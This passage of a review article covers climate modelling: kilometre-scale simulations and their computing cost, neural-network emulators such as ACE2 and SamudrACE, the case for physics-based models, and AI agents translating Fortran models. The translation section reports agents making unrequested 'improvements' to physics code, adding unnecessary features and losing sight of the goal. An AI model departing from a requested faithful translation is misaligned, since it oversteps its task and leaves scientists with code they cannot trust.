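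| Model | Cell width | Machine | Simulated days per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination Earth models | 10 km | about 100 nodes | 730–1,100 |
| Destination Earth models | 5 km | about 200 nodes | about 180 |
| SCREAM (atmosphere and land) | 3.25 km | Frontier, 32,768 graphics processors | 458 |
| ICON (atmosphere, land and ocean) | 1.25 km | LUMI, about 95% of its graphics processors | 69 |
| ICON (with carbon cycle) | 1.25 km | Alps, 8,192 chips | 91.8 |
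| ICON (with carbon cycle) | 1.25 km | JUPITER, 20,480 chips | 145.7 |

Klocke and colleagues estimate that SCREAM would manage only 26 simulated days per day with 1.25 km cells on the same hardware. The figure for their own model comes from a benchmark of three simulated hours, during which the model wrote no regular output. The benchmark measured the model's speed but did not test how good its climate is. They planned to follow it with a 13-month simulation.

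They also estimate that JUPITER could simulate two emissions scenarios for 30 years, with three runs of each, in about half a year. That would take essentially the whole machine. At the same rate, the thousand runs that Schneider and colleagues want would take about 80 years.

Destination Earth's developers also use its models for what they call storylines, which need few runs. They replay a recent weather event in a different climate by changing the background temperature while pulling the simulated large-scale winds towards those in ERA5, so that the same storm forms each time. When they replayed Hurricane Helene, which struck the United States in September 2024, rainfall in the region they examined came to 247 mm in the climate of the 1950s, 264 mm in today's and 271 mm in a world 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Emergency planners can use such figures directly. But because the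 method prescribes the winds, planners cannot use it to tell whether hurricanes like Helene will become more common.

### Does the rain fall in the right places?

In 2023 Schneider and colleagues wrote that kilometre-scale models still had some of the old errors in tropical rainfall, and that refining the grid from 10 km to 1 km had so far improved accuracy only slightly. They added that without calibration, large-scale errors can be bigger on the finer grid.

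Newer results support them on rainfall. *Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (Van Heerwaarden, Veerman and colleagues, 2026) examined 30-year simulations with ICON and IFS-FESOM from the European project nextGEMS. The Köppen-Geiger system uses monthly temperature and rainfall to sort land into climate types, such as tropical rainforest and hot desert. The models assigned the right type to about two thirds of grid points, with IFS-FESOM scoring roughly ten percentage points higher than ICON.

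To find the cause of the mistakes, van Heerwaarden and colleagues replaced either the simulated temperature or the simulated rainfall with observed values and reclassified each point. In both models, correcting the rainfall fixed more of the mistakes than correcting the temperature. In central Australia, ICON produced four times the observed summer rain, and it turned nearly all of the continent's hot desert into wetter climate types. In the Congo Basin, ICON reproduced very little of the rainforest climate and IFS-FESOM essentially none.

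Such errors matter for planning because they are larger than the change the models are meant to predict. ICON and IFS-FESOM differ by about 7 percentage points in how much of the world's land they classify as hot desert, while the predicted change by the late 2040s is only about 1 point. Palmer and Stevens found the same problem in CMIP5. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the models' errors because it sets five simulated years against 30 years of observations. A small error near a threshold can also change the climate type, but neither effect can account for a fourfold excess of rain.

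However, these simulations used atmospheric cells of 9 to 10 km, so they do not test a 1 km grid. That cell size is at the fine end of the range Schneider and colleagues themselves recommend. ICON calculated its storms without a formula for deep convection, but the rising air in a thunderstorm is often narrower than a 10 km cell. Van Heerwaarden and colleagues suggest that this may be why ICON simulated so much rain in the wrong places, and they do not rule out that the models need finer grids. ICON's poor result is therefore evidence against dropping the convection formula at 10 km, but it leaves open whether modellers can safely drop it at 1 km.

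Kilometre-scale models have done well on temperature. Van Heerwaarden and colleagues cite Brunner and colleagues (2026), who found that two versions of IFS-FESOM reproduced observed temperatures far better than any CMIP-type coupled model. Other gains are less consistent. *The futures of climate modeling* (Bordoni, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that finer grids give tropical cyclones more realistic strength, but that the models still disagree about the storms' structure. It also reports that one fine-grid ocean model reproduced past trends in sea surface temperature better than coarser ones, but that other models did not show this improvement.

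Schneider and colleagues claimed that going from 10 km to 1 km brings little benefit, based on a comparison from 2020. The multi-decade simulations since then have used cells of 5 to 10 km, so they cannot show whether the claim is right. The 13-month run that Klocke and colleagues planned would be long enough to check the daily and seasonal cycles of rain, but too short to check trends or rare extremes.

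### Fine simulations as training data

Kilometre-scale models can supply training data that developers of hybrid models otherwise lack. Developers average the fine output over large blocks to get the state that a coarse model would represent. From the same output they calculate how much heat and moisture the storms inside each block carried upward. They can then train a neural network to predict this transport from the block averages. Researchers also use kilometre-scale output to train generative models that add local detail to coarse projections.

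Kilometre-scale models and machine learning depend on each other, as Bordoni and colleagues point out. The kilometre-scale models take too much computing power to run hundreds of times, so their users will almost certainly need emulators to estimate the probability of different outcomes. Stevens and colleagues go further and call AI one of the main reasons to build their proposed centres. They expect the greatest benefit from large AI models that learn from the simulations together with other data, such as measurements of rivers, crops and ecosystems.

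Schneider and colleagues would instead train on finer simulations of small patches, which also capture low clouds. But a patch needs winds and temperatures at its edges from another source, and its storms cannot affect the weather elsewhere. Global simulations include those effects, but a network trained on them would also learn their errors. For example, ICON produces too much rain in Australian summers, and a network trained on that output would learn to do the same.

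### How to divide the computing time

Palmer and Stevens wrote that the only way to learn how much a 1 km grid helps is to build such models and run them. That is now possible, and Klocke and colleagues give enough figures to estimate how much other work those runs would displace. A 10 km version of ICON, without ocean biology, simulated about 798 days per day of computing on 40 nodes of four chips each. JUPITER has 5,884 nodes and would need half a year to complete six 30-year runs at 1.25 km. In the same time, it could complete roughly 2,000 runs of that length at 10 km.

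The most useful test would compare cells of 10 km and 1.25 km using the same total computing time. Modellers would run one model at both cell sizes with observed sea surface temperatures, calibrating both versions so that they don't mistake a badly adjusted parameter for an effect of the grid. They would use the computing time saved at 10 km for more thorough calibration, then score both versions on regional rainfall and its extremes against observations not used in the calibration. A further pair of runs with a warmer ocean would show whether the versions also differ in how rain changes with warming.

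Two ten-year runs at 1.25 km, one with observed and one with warmer seas, are feasible. At the speed Klocke and colleagues measured on 1,024 nodes, they would occupy about a third of JUPITER for two months. The computing needed for calibration is less certain. Dunbar and colleagues used 49 simulated years to fit two parameters in their simplified test, and simulating 49 years at 1.25 km would take all of JUPITER about two months. A realistic model has many more parameters to fit.

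If the 1.25 km version places rain much more accurately, or predicts changes that the 10 km version doesn't reproduce at any plausible setting, it should get a large share of the computing time, even though only a handful of runs would be possible. If thorough calibration of the 10 km version removes most of these differences, planners would gain more from 2,000 runs at 10 km.

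## The case for learned emulators of the whole climate system

Hybrid models and kilometre-scale models both solve physical equations on a grid, so computing power limits how many runs a modelling centre can make. A time-stepping emulator replaces the equations with a neural network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere or ocean from the present one. Its developers train it on a reanalysis such as ERA5 or on the output of a physics-based model, known as the reference model. The emulator can then simulate more than a thousand years a day on a single graphics processor. Supporters want modelling centres to simulate a few hundred years with a computationally demanding reference model, then use an emulator to produce the many thousands of years needed to estimate rare events. This plan still needs a good reference model, because the emulator reproduces that model's errors along with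 its climate.

### How ACE2 simulates the atmosphere

ACE2 is the second version of a climate emulator from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes two copies of the emulator, one trained on ERA5 and the other on output from SHiELD, a physics-based atmosphere model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL). Both have grid cells about 100 km wide and divide the atmosphere into eight layers.

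| Role | Quantities | Number of maps |
|---|---|---|
| State (input and output) | Temperature, water content, eastward wind and northward wind in each layer; surface pressure; temperature of land and ice surfaces; temperature and humidity at 2 m; winds at 10 m | 38 |
| Forcing (input only) | Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere; carbon dioxide; sea surface temperature; land, ocean and sea ice fractions; surface height | 7 |
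| Diagnostics (output only) | Rain and snow; heat and moisture leaving the surface; radiation; moisture transport; two standard weather-map quantities | 12 |

The 38 state maps contain about 2.5 million numbers in all. ACE2 advances them by six hours at a time:

y(t+Δt) = C[N_θ(x(t), b(t))]

where:

- x(t) is the present state and b(t) the forcing;
- N_θ is the neural network, with about 450 million adjustable parameters θ;
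- C is a fixed set of corrections, which also use the previous state;
- y is the full set of 50 output maps, and Δt is six hours.

The 38 state maps in y become the next x. The program combines them with the forcing for the new time and runs the network again. Simulating a century takes about 146,000 runs. Inside the network, some operations combine all the quantities at one grid point. Others break each map into waves of different lengths around the globe and adjust those waves, which carries information between distant places.

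During training, ACE2 takes two steps from a recorded state, and the loss measures the squared error of both:

L = ‖ŷ(t+6h) − y(t+6h)‖² + ‖ŷ(t+12h) − y(t+12h)‖²

Here ŷ is the prediction and y is the record. The calculation scales the outputs so that no single quantity dominates, and it gives some of them extra weight.

### Conserving air and water

The network has no built-in rule that air and water cannot appear from nothing. In the first version of the emulator, presented in *ACE* (2023), the average surface pressure drifted unrealistically. ACE2 therefore corrects every prediction in four steps:

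1. It sets negative values of moisture, precipitation and radiation to zero.
2. It changes surface pressure by the same amount everywhere, so that the total mass of dry air stays constant.
3. It multiplies precipitation everywhere by one factor, so that global evaporation minus precipitation equals the change in the air's water content.
4. It adjusts the transport of moisture between columns so that the water budget of each column balances.

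For example, if the network predicts average evaporation of 3.1 mm a day and precipitation of 3.0 mm, with no change in the water content of the air, the third step multiplies all precipitation by 3.1/3.0. The corrections come before the loss calculation, so the network is trained to make its corrected output accurate.

Watt-Meyer and colleagues also trained versions without these constraints. In those versions, the pressure of dry air varied by up to 20 pascals, and the global water budget was wrong by more than 0.2 mm a day at some time steps. They still completed ten-year runs, so the constraints are probably not the only reason that ACE2 is stable. The full ACE2, which does not conserve energy exactly, ran for 1,000 years under a repeating annual cycle without drifting.

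Given observed sea surface temperatures, ACE2 reproduces the rise in air temperature since 1940 and the shifts in rainfall that accompany El Niño. The version trained on SHiELD had errors in ten-year averages that were typically only 1.1 to 1.5 times the difference between two SHiELD runs. The version trained on ERA5 produced about 28% too many tropical cyclones. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) notes that this version also has no input for aerosols and no explicit land model.

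### Why a better forecast can give a worse climate

The loss covers 12 hours, but a climate simulation lasts for decades. A tiny error that always has the same sign barely affects the loss, yet it can build up over thousands of steps. If each step left the air 0.0001 °C too cold and nothing pulled the temperature back, the simulated air would be about 1.5 °C too cold after ten years. If the ordinary error at each grid point is 0.5 °C, this bias adds only 0.00000001 to a mean squared error of 0.25. Prescribed sea temperatures would limit such a drift in ACE2, but they do not remove every bias.

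Watt-Meyer and colleagues found this mismatch when they trained ACE2 four times on each dataset, changing only the random starting values of the parameters. The losses were nearly identical and fell steadily. The error in the simulated climate fell for roughly the first 50,000 updates, after which it sometimes rose and sometimes recovered later. One of the four copies trained on SHiELD data was much worse than the others at reproducing year-to-year changes in global temperature.

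Developers therefore save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data, and choose among the checkpoints by their climate. For ACE2, they ran eight five-year simulations from each checkpoint and calculated

α = (1/n) Σ_c √⟨(Ŷ_c − Y_c)²⟩

where Ŷ_c and Y_c are the simulated and true long-term averages of output c, the angled brackets denote a global average, and n is the number of outputs. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest α from each training run. To choose among the four runs, they used twelve five-year simulations spread over 1940–2000, leaving 2001–2010 for the final test. This procedure needs a known climate to compare with. For a warmer climate, only a physics-based model can supply one.

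The latest version, ACE2.5, shows the same conflict between accurate weather forecasts and a realistic long-term climate. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, expected longer training to improve its forecasts, but stopped early because longer initial training had made the long-term climate of some copies worse. Many weather models predict the change in the state. The team avoided this method because it often caused large biases in long runs, even though it improved forecasts.

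ACE2.5 takes daily steps and adds random noise to each one, so that it can produce different plausible outcomes. During training it makes two predictions, x₁ and x₂, of the true value y. The main part of the loss is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Suppose a place is equally likely to get no rain or 10 mm. If a model predicts the average, 5 mm, both times, its loss is 5. If it draws each prediction at random from the two possible amounts, its loss averages 2.5, so training no longer favours a blurred forecast. ACE2 keeps only 36% of the variance of ERA5's rainfall at the finest scales on its grid, while ACE2.5 keeps 86%.

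A smaller part of the loss function evaluates spatial patterns. When McGibbon and colleagues left this part out, the error in long-term average temperature rose from 0.20 to 0.94 °C. With the full loss, all four copies they trained produced similar climates, so they did not have to pick the best one.

### Adding an ocean: SamudrACE

ACE2 takes sea surface temperature as an input, so it cannot generate an El Niño or predict how much heat the ocean will absorb. In *SamudrACE*, Duncan, Wu and colleagues (2025) coupled it to Samudra, an ocean emulator that predicts sea level, as well as temperature, salinity and currents at 19 depths. They also extended Samudra to predict sea ice.

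The ocean changes more slowly than the air, so Samudra takes five-day steps. ACE2 first takes 20 six-hour steps with the sea temperature and ice held fixed. The program then averages the winds, precipitation and heat flow at the surface over those five days, and Samudra uses the averages to advance the ocean one step. ACE2 then continues with the new sea temperature and ice.

Duncan and colleagues trained the system on a 200-year simulation by CM4, GFDL's physics-based climate model, with greenhouse gases fixed at pre-industrial levels. They used 155 years for training, 5 for choosing checkpoints and 40 for testing. They first trained each emulator separately, with CM4 supplying the conditions at the sea surface. When they connected the two, the long-term surface temperature was wrong by 2.3 °C on average. Training Samudra further while it was connected to ACE2 reduced this error to 0.36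 °C. Finally, they trained both networks together.

SamudrACE simulates about 1,500 years a day on one graphics processor. It runs stably for centuries and produces its own El Niño events, but they recur too regularly. Sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific vary too much on timescales of two to four years, with a peak near three, and too little on longer ones. Its strongest La Niña, the cool phase of the cycle, was 1.6 °C below average, compared with 2.4 °C in CM4. More training data might help, because in tests of the ocean emulator the size of El Niño fluctuations kept getting more accurate with up to 160 years of data, although errors in most long-term averages stopped shrinking at about 80 years.

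Random noise in the atmosphere also seems to help. Wu, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation*, built a version of SamudrACE for E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model. They trained two copies with noise in the atmosphere and two without. Both copies with noise produced irregular El Niño cycles like E3SM's, though with too little variation at periods of 1.5 to 2 years. One of the copies without noise produced a nearly regular cycle. Two copies of each type are a small sample, but the faulty copy's average temperature and rainfall were as accurate as those of the other copy without noise, so choosing checkpoints by their average climate, as developers do, would not have detected the fault.

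Coupling can also amplify errors. In the seas between Greenland and Norway, Samudra's temperature error was 0.15 °C when E3SM supplied the atmosphere and 2.1 °C when the two emulators ran together. A misplaced ice edge changes the heat flow into the air, and the altered air moves the ice edge further. Globally, the emulator differed from E3SM by 0.62 °C in average surface temperature, less than E3SM's own error of 1.13 °C against sea surface observations.

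### Learning from the observed climate: DLESyM

An emulator of a physics-based model inherits that model's errors. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, found that copies of ACE2 trained on SHiELD reproduced that model's excess of hot days, while the copy trained on ERA5 matched ERA5. Training on a reanalysis avoids the biases of a free-running climate model but limits the emulator to climates that have already occurred.

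DLESyM, the Deep Learning Earth System Model, takes this second route. Its training data were mainly reanalysis, plus satellite measurements of the infrared radiation leaving the Earth. According to *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), its developers deliberately kept the number of predicted quantities small. One network predicts the atmosphere every six hours and another predicts sea surface temperature, but the model has no deep ocean. The training loss covers one day of prediction for the atmosphere and eight days for the ocean.

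*A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation* (2024) reports a 1,000-year simulation with negligible drift in global temperature and little blurring of individual weather systems. In several respects, the simulated climate was at least as realistic as that of leading CMIP6 models with similar grids. The model's developers recommend it for studying internal variability and consider it suitable only for the current climate. *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026) presents a companion model of the upper ocean and sea ice, which so far runs with a prescribed atmosphere.

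### What emulators are for

Researchers already use emulators to produce very large ensembles. Designers of dams and nuclear plants need to know how much rain falls in a storm with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 or less, and no weather record is long enough to show this. In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) simulated 10,560 years with ACE2, which took one graphics processor about a week. They then compared statistical estimates for the United States with storms in the simulation. The common method of fitting a curve to each year's wettest day gave estimates that were much too high, while fitting only the 500 or so wettest days in the whole ensemble worked well. They were testing statistical methods, and they write that researchers still have to establish whether emulators are fit for estimating real extremes.

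*Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes a similar use for tropical cyclones. An emulator generates the large-scale weather on a 100 km grid, and a second network adds detail down to 3 km in a chosen region.

Filling in missing scenarios has worked in a simplified setting. Ai2 connected ACE2 to an ocean that stores heat but has no currents, and trained it on simulations with present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. Beucler and colleagues report that it then reproduced a climate with tripled carbon dioxide that was not in its training data, including the change in extreme rain. This test involved interpolating between climates that had already settled. Emulating whole emissions scenarios with a full ocean is still a proposal. If it succeeds, Beucler and colleagues expect a large ensemble to need less than 1% of the computing the physics-based model needs.

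Work on attributing extreme events to climate change is at an earlier stage. Researchers would simulate the same event, or many like it, with and without human-caused warming. Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, cite a study that used the hybrid model NeuralGCM to reproduce the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. That study noted the lack of an interactive land surface as a limitation. ACE2 has a related weakness because its state does not include soil moisture, and dry soil can prolong a heatwave. In Zhang's tests, summer land temperatures in the ACE2 emulators lost nearly all correlation with their earlier values within 8 days, compared with 11 days in ERA5 and 12 in SHiELD. Attribution also requires changing greenhouse gases and other forcings independently, which an emulator cannot learn to do from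 the historical record alone.

Another proposed use of emulators is parameter tuning. Beucler and colleagues point to ACE2-NEMO, which joins ACE2 to a conventional ocean model. Ocean modellers could use it to try many parameter values without running a computationally demanding atmosphere model each time. An emulator is less useful for tuning the model it was trained to emulate, because it has learned the climate produced by only one set of parameter values. Modellers would need to train it on runs with other values before it could predict their effects.

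Forecasting weeks to months ahead is closest to routine use. In the AI Weather Quest, a contest that ECMWF began in 2025, teams submit real-time forecasts every week for three and four weeks ahead. FuXi-S2S, a network trained on ERA5 that steps forward one day at a time, had the highest score among the largely data-driven entries when Beucler and colleagues wrote their review. Forecasts for whole seasons are still mostly at the research stage. Pallotta and colleagues cite promising results for the tropics from NeuralGCM runs on past seasons, and *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) applies a Google weather model to the same problem. The developers of DLESyM-Ocean propose using it for seasonal forecasts once they have coupled it to an atmosphere model.

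### Plans for coupled emulators and NeuralGCM+

Neither SamudrACE nor its E3SM version can yet simulate global warming, because both learned from a pre-industrial climate. Ai2 next aims to reproduce the standard CMIP experiments, including the historical period and the runs with rising carbon dioxide, after training on a few hundred years of output from the reference model.

The E3SM project set dates for this work in E3SM's *2026: AI 1-year Roadmap*:

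- *By April 2026:* help Ai2 finish training the coupled pre-industrial emulator.
- *By July 2026:* train atmosphere-only and coupled emulators on historical simulations, and try to falsify their predictions.
- *July to December 2026:* develop emulators of the components of the next version of E3SM, on a finer grid.
- *October to December 2026:* fine-tune them as a coupled system.

Wu and colleagues published the pre-industrial emulator in August, but still described accounting for changes in greenhouse gases and aerosols as future work. The historical emulator therefore seems to be taking longer than planned.

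Ai2 is also developing a hybrid for long-term projections. On 4 November 2026 it announced NeuralGCM+, a three-year project to extend Google's NeuralGCM, with funding from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and technical support from Google Research. Ai2 continues to develop ACE, but acknowledges that emulators trained only on historical data struggle to project future climates. NeuralGCM's network works on one column of air at a time, which Ai2 thinks may be easier to learn and more likely to hold in a warmer world.

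NeuralGCM's developers plan to connect it to an ocean and sea ice model and run stable simulations spanning several decades. They aim to reproduce regional temperature and rainfall over the past 50 years with smaller errors than conventional models. They also plan to add more established physics and test the model on warmer climates left out of its training, using conventional climate models as the reference. One intended use is projecting rainfall and water supply in the southwestern United States up to mid-century.

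Stability will be an early test of these emulators. Pallotta and colleagues ran two newer versions of NeuralGCM using observed sea temperatures from recent decades. Only three runs of one version remained stable to the end of 2014, and no run of the other version, which was designed to predict rainfall directly, remained stable that long.

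## The case for keeping physics-based models at the centre

Developers still need physics-based models to train and test emulators, so some climate scientists conclude that AI should assist those models rather than replace them. Gavin Schmidt, who also finds progress on hybrid models slow, supports this view in his November 2026 assessment. He considers emulation a success for calibrating models, filling in missing scenarios and enlarging ensembles. In these uses, keeping the original physics-based model lets researchers compare the emulator with it and judge how far to trust the emulator.

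### What emulators lack

Schmidt's main objection is that emulators learn correlations, not physics, and depend on those correlations persisting. In ERA5, for example, the weather usually resembles the weather a few hours earlier, so a network trained on ERA5 learns to keep the air close to its present state. If a researcher suddenly warms the whole ocean by several degrees, a physics-based model calculates the extra heat and moisture leaving the sea, and the air warms. The emulator may keep the air near its old temperature because its training data contain no such abrupt change in the ocean. Schmidt reports that emulators in AIMIP responded to uniform ocean warming in very different and mostly unreliable ways.

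Results presented at a recent workshop in Seattle suggest that modellers could remedy this by training emulators on simulations with nearly random patterns of ocean temperature. Such patterns are unrealistic, but they may help a network separate causes from coincidences. The training data would have to come from physics-based models, which modellers would need to run in unfamiliar ways.

Schmidt adds that no emulator is yet a real climate model, partly because emulators lack a climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Many take sea surface warming as an input. The version of ACE2 with a simplified ocean, which reproduced a climate with tripled carbon dioxide, is a partial exception. In an earlier RealClimate post, from December 2024, Schmidt wrote that FourCastNet, an AI weather model, cannot help explain the unusual climate of 2023 and 2024 because it has no energy balance and no input for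 aerosols.

Climate scientists also test physics-based models by simulating the last ice age, but they cannot test emulators this way. About 20,000 years ago, the air held roughly a third less carbon dioxide than before industrialisation, and ice sheets covered much of North America. Sediments and ice cores give evidence of the temperatures, which scientists use to check the simulations. An emulator trained on the weather since 1940 has no training data from conditions like these.

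Finally, Schmidt argues that emulators don't help researchers understand why the climate changes. In a physics-based model, a researcher can switch off one process, such as sea-ice melt, and see how much of the warming disappears. A researcher can also change an emulator's inputs, but the result explains little if the emulator has learned a coincidental correlation.

Training on simulations with rising carbon dioxide may overcome some of these limits. Ai2 plans such training but has chosen the hybrid NeuralGCM+ for its new long-term projections, which suggests that it takes these limits seriously.

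### How AI models depend on physics-based ones

Beucler and colleagues make a related argument about AI weather models, whose success might seem to make physics-based models unnecessary. AI weather models depend on them in three ways:

- *Training and testing.* Developers use reanalyses such as ERA5, which a physics-based model helps to produce.
- *Starting states.* A forecast generally begins from a state of the atmosphere that forecasters obtain by correcting a physics-based forecast with new observations.
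- *Inputs.* For forecasts several weeks ahead, AI models often take physics-based forecasts as inputs.

If physics-based models deteriorate, so do the data, starting states and benchmarks that AI models rely on. AI therefore "shifts, rather than removes" the need for physics-based models, as Beucler and colleagues put it. AI models can also inherit faults from their training data. In those trained on reanalyses, small differences in the starting state can grow too slowly or hardly at all, which Beucler and colleagues trace partly to the reanalyses themselves.

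The argument is weakest for existing training data, since ERA5 would remain available even if modelling centres closed. It is stronger for starting states, because forecasters need new ones every day. It is strongest for climate emulators, whose developers need new simulations for any climate that has not yet occurred.

Some developers are trying to end machine learning's dependence on physics-based models. GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather learn to forecast directly from observations, without a conventional starting state. Beucler and colleagues reply that even these systems use observational products that contain physical modelling. Better instruments might reduce that reliance for weather, but climate projections cover conditions nobody can observe, such as a world with twice the present carbon dioxide.

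### The case for a variety of tools

In *The futures of climate modeling*, Bordoni and colleagues use the history of successful predictions to argue that climate science should not rely entirely on one method. Weather forecasts improved over 40 years through finer grids, better formulas for small-scale processes, larger ensembles and more observations. The first successful El Niño forecast, for the 1986 event, came from a very simple model of the tropical atmosphere and ocean. The US weather agency NOAA still includes that model in its El Niño forecasts, and it remains competitive with far more complex models.

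The clearest example is Syukuro Manabe, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for predicting global warming. Manabe and colleagues added one part of the climate system at a time:

| Stage | New prediction |
|---|---|
| Radiation and convection in a column of air | The lower atmosphere warms while the stratosphere cools |
| Winds and sea ice | The poles warm most at the surface, and the tropics warm most high in the atmosphere |
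| Land and ocean currents | Land warms more than ocean, and the Southern Ocean can cool for a time |

Observations have since confirmed all of these predictions. Because each stage added only a few processes, Manabe's group could tell which process caused which change.

Bordoni and colleagues worry that a massive investment in one approach would leave too little for the others, and no approach has yet transformed climate modelling by itself. In the early 2000s, many climate scientists expected a breakthrough from placing a small, detailed cloud model inside every column of a global one. The technique improved their understanding of tropical weather and later supplied training data for machine learning, but it also introduced new errors.

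This history is a good reason to keep several kinds of model, including simple ones, but it doesn't show how much a funding agency should spend on each. Schneider and colleagues or Palmer and Stevens could accept every example and still want most of the computing time for their own plan.

### Physics-based models also rely on tuning

Supporters of AI can reply that physics-based models share many of these weaknesses. Bordoni and colleagues acknowledge that many parameterisations are ad hoc, that tuning can mask one error with another, and that modellers lack rigorous and reproducible standards for tuning. The models also give different estimates of climate sensitivity, which *legoESM* (Gentine, Balwada and colleagues, 2026) describes as still uncertain by about 50%.

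Physics-based formulas can also fail in a warmer climate. Gentine and colleagues tested ten formulas for deep convection against detailed storm simulations at sea surface temperatures of about 22, 27 and 32 °C. Even after they calibrated each formula on all three cases together, three became markedly less accurate as the sea warmed, while another improved. Calibration made one formula about three times as accurate overall, but changed most of them little and made two slightly worse. Better parameter values could not correct the formulas' wrong form.

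Modellers can't check physics-based projections against the future either, but they have some evidence of how the models perform when the climate changes, including evidence from the ice age and from Manabe's predictions, which were later confirmed. The satellite record now covers more than 40 years, long enough for regional trends to emerge from natural fluctuations. Some of this evidence is unfavourable. Bordoni and colleagues ask whether the models respond to greenhouse gases with the right strength, because modelled and observed trends differ in the tropical Pacific.

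These are serious objections to trusting physics-based projections, and they support hybrid models, which can replace the doubtful tuned formulas. They are not a reason to replace physics-based models with emulators, which either inherit those formulas or learn only from the observed climate.

### AI agents that translate climate models

Another complaint is that physics-based models are slow and use old code. Most are written in Fortran for ordinary processors, while new supercomputers get most of their power from graphics processors. Some groups have spent years and millions of dollars translating their models, but Schmidt writes that the time and expense have deterred most. AI agents, which can write, run and correct code with little supervision, have made translation much faster.

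The best-documented case is FESOM2, an ocean and sea ice model from Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute. It is the ocean component of the institute's CMIP7 model and of one of the models in Destination Earth. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents translated the 74,000 lines of Fortran that a standard simulation uses into C, and then into a form of C++ that runs on graphics processors. The team recorded changes to the code on 10 days for the first stage and 7 for the second.

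An earlier attempt had failed because the AI kept making small "improvements", such as simplifying how seawater expands with heat. The team therefore required a line-by-line translation and counted any difference from the original as an error. The translation still had one constant as 0.000000001 instead of 0.1. The model passed short tests, then became unstable in the central Arctic after about 110 simulated days. A comment in the code gave the wrong value, which delayed finding the error by several working sessions.

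Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, then used agents to produce a version in the programming framework JAX. They required each routine to match the C version almost to rounding error, with relative differences of about 10⁻¹⁵ for simple operations and 10⁻¹² for sums. They also simulated 1958–2019 with both the JAX version and the original Fortran. The two versions' average sea surface temperatures typically differed by 0.004 °C, while each differed from observations by 0.61 °C.

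The long simulation was necessary because an earlier JAX version leaked fresh water, and the fault appeared only as a slow drift in salinity over decades. The final agreement is strong evidence that the JAX version reproduces FESOM2 faithfully, including its errors. It leaves out some parts of FESOM2, such as tides, icebergs and ocean biology, and runs only with a prescribed atmosphere.

### What gradients add

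The original FESOM2 cannot calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter its results. JAX does this by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation in the program. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CLM-JAX v3.2.46*, write the calculation as

λₙ = (∂Φ/∂Sₙ)ᵀ λₙ₊₁

where Sₙ is the model's state at step n, Φ is the calculation that produces the next state, and λₙ is the sensitivity of the chosen result to Sₙ. The program runs the model forward, then works backward from the last step to the first. The same backward pass can give the sensitivity to every parameter.

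In FESOM2-JAX, one backward pass calculated how a mixing parameter at each of about 127,000 points affected the average depth of the ocean's mixed surface layer. Testing each point separately would have required about 127,000 simulations. The calculation with gradients took 4.7 times as long as an ordinary simulation of the same length.

However, that simulation covered six hours. The program has to store the model's state at every step, so one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory can handle only about a day without extra recalculation. Chaos is a more basic limit, because the sensitivities grow exponentially in long simulations and stop being useful. Gradients therefore do not yet replace ensemble Kalman methods for calibrating a climate model against averages over months or years. Gradients work better for less chaotic parts of the climate system. Gentine and colleagues used them to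 reduce a land model's average warm bias from 1.09 to 0.30 °C, but measured the improvement against the same ERA5 data they had used for calibration.

### Later translations

Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026), in *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*, used agents to translate a 19,000-line land model into JAX. Getting the gradients right meant fixing 48 further errors, one of which produced a gradient of about 10¹⁴⁵. The agents fixed 81% of them on the first attempt, with an estimated 10 to 15 hours of human oversight. But the test covered only one walnut orchard for one month.

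Yuan and colleagues have since produced a JAX version of a much larger model, the Community Land Model, including its crops and its carbon and nitrogen cycles. To decide how close a match to expect, they ran the original ten times with differences of about 10⁻¹⁴ °C in the starting soil temperature. Over five simulated years, the JAX version generally differed from the original by less than those ten runs differed from one another. Work has also begun on atmosphere models, and *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes moving the global model NICAM from Fortran to C++.

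The most ambitious project is legoESM, which Gentine and colleagues built in nine months, mostly with AI agents. It has about 620,000 lines of model code and offers more than 160 interchangeable formulas, many from established models. Between 60°S and 60°N, its average sea surface temperature at each latitude stays within about 0.3 °C of that in NEMO, an established ocean model. Its atmosphere has not been calibrated and is too cold. Gentine and colleagues call the model a demonstration and say it is less complex than established ones.

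Human experts remained essential because the agents made subtle mistakes, added unnecessary features and often lost sight of the goal. The agents also needed trusted models and standard tests to check their work against, and few such tests exist for land, sea ice or the coupled climate. As code becomes easier to produce, Gentine and colleagues expect the tests and reference data to become a more valuable part of a model than the code.

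### How much faster the translated models are

The reported gains in speed depend heavily on the comparison.

| Translated model | Hardware or setting | Compared with | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FESOM2 in C++, fine grids | Node with four A100 graphics processors | Node with 128 ordinary cores | 1.6–3.7 |
| FESOM2-JAX, coarse grid | Eight A100s | Fortran on four ordinary nodes | 0.8 |
| FESOM2-JAX, coarse grid | Four newer GH200 chips | Fortran on four ordinary nodes | 1.3 |
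| Community Land Model in JAX | One A800 graphics processor | Fortran on 64 ordinary cores | 2.6–4.0 |
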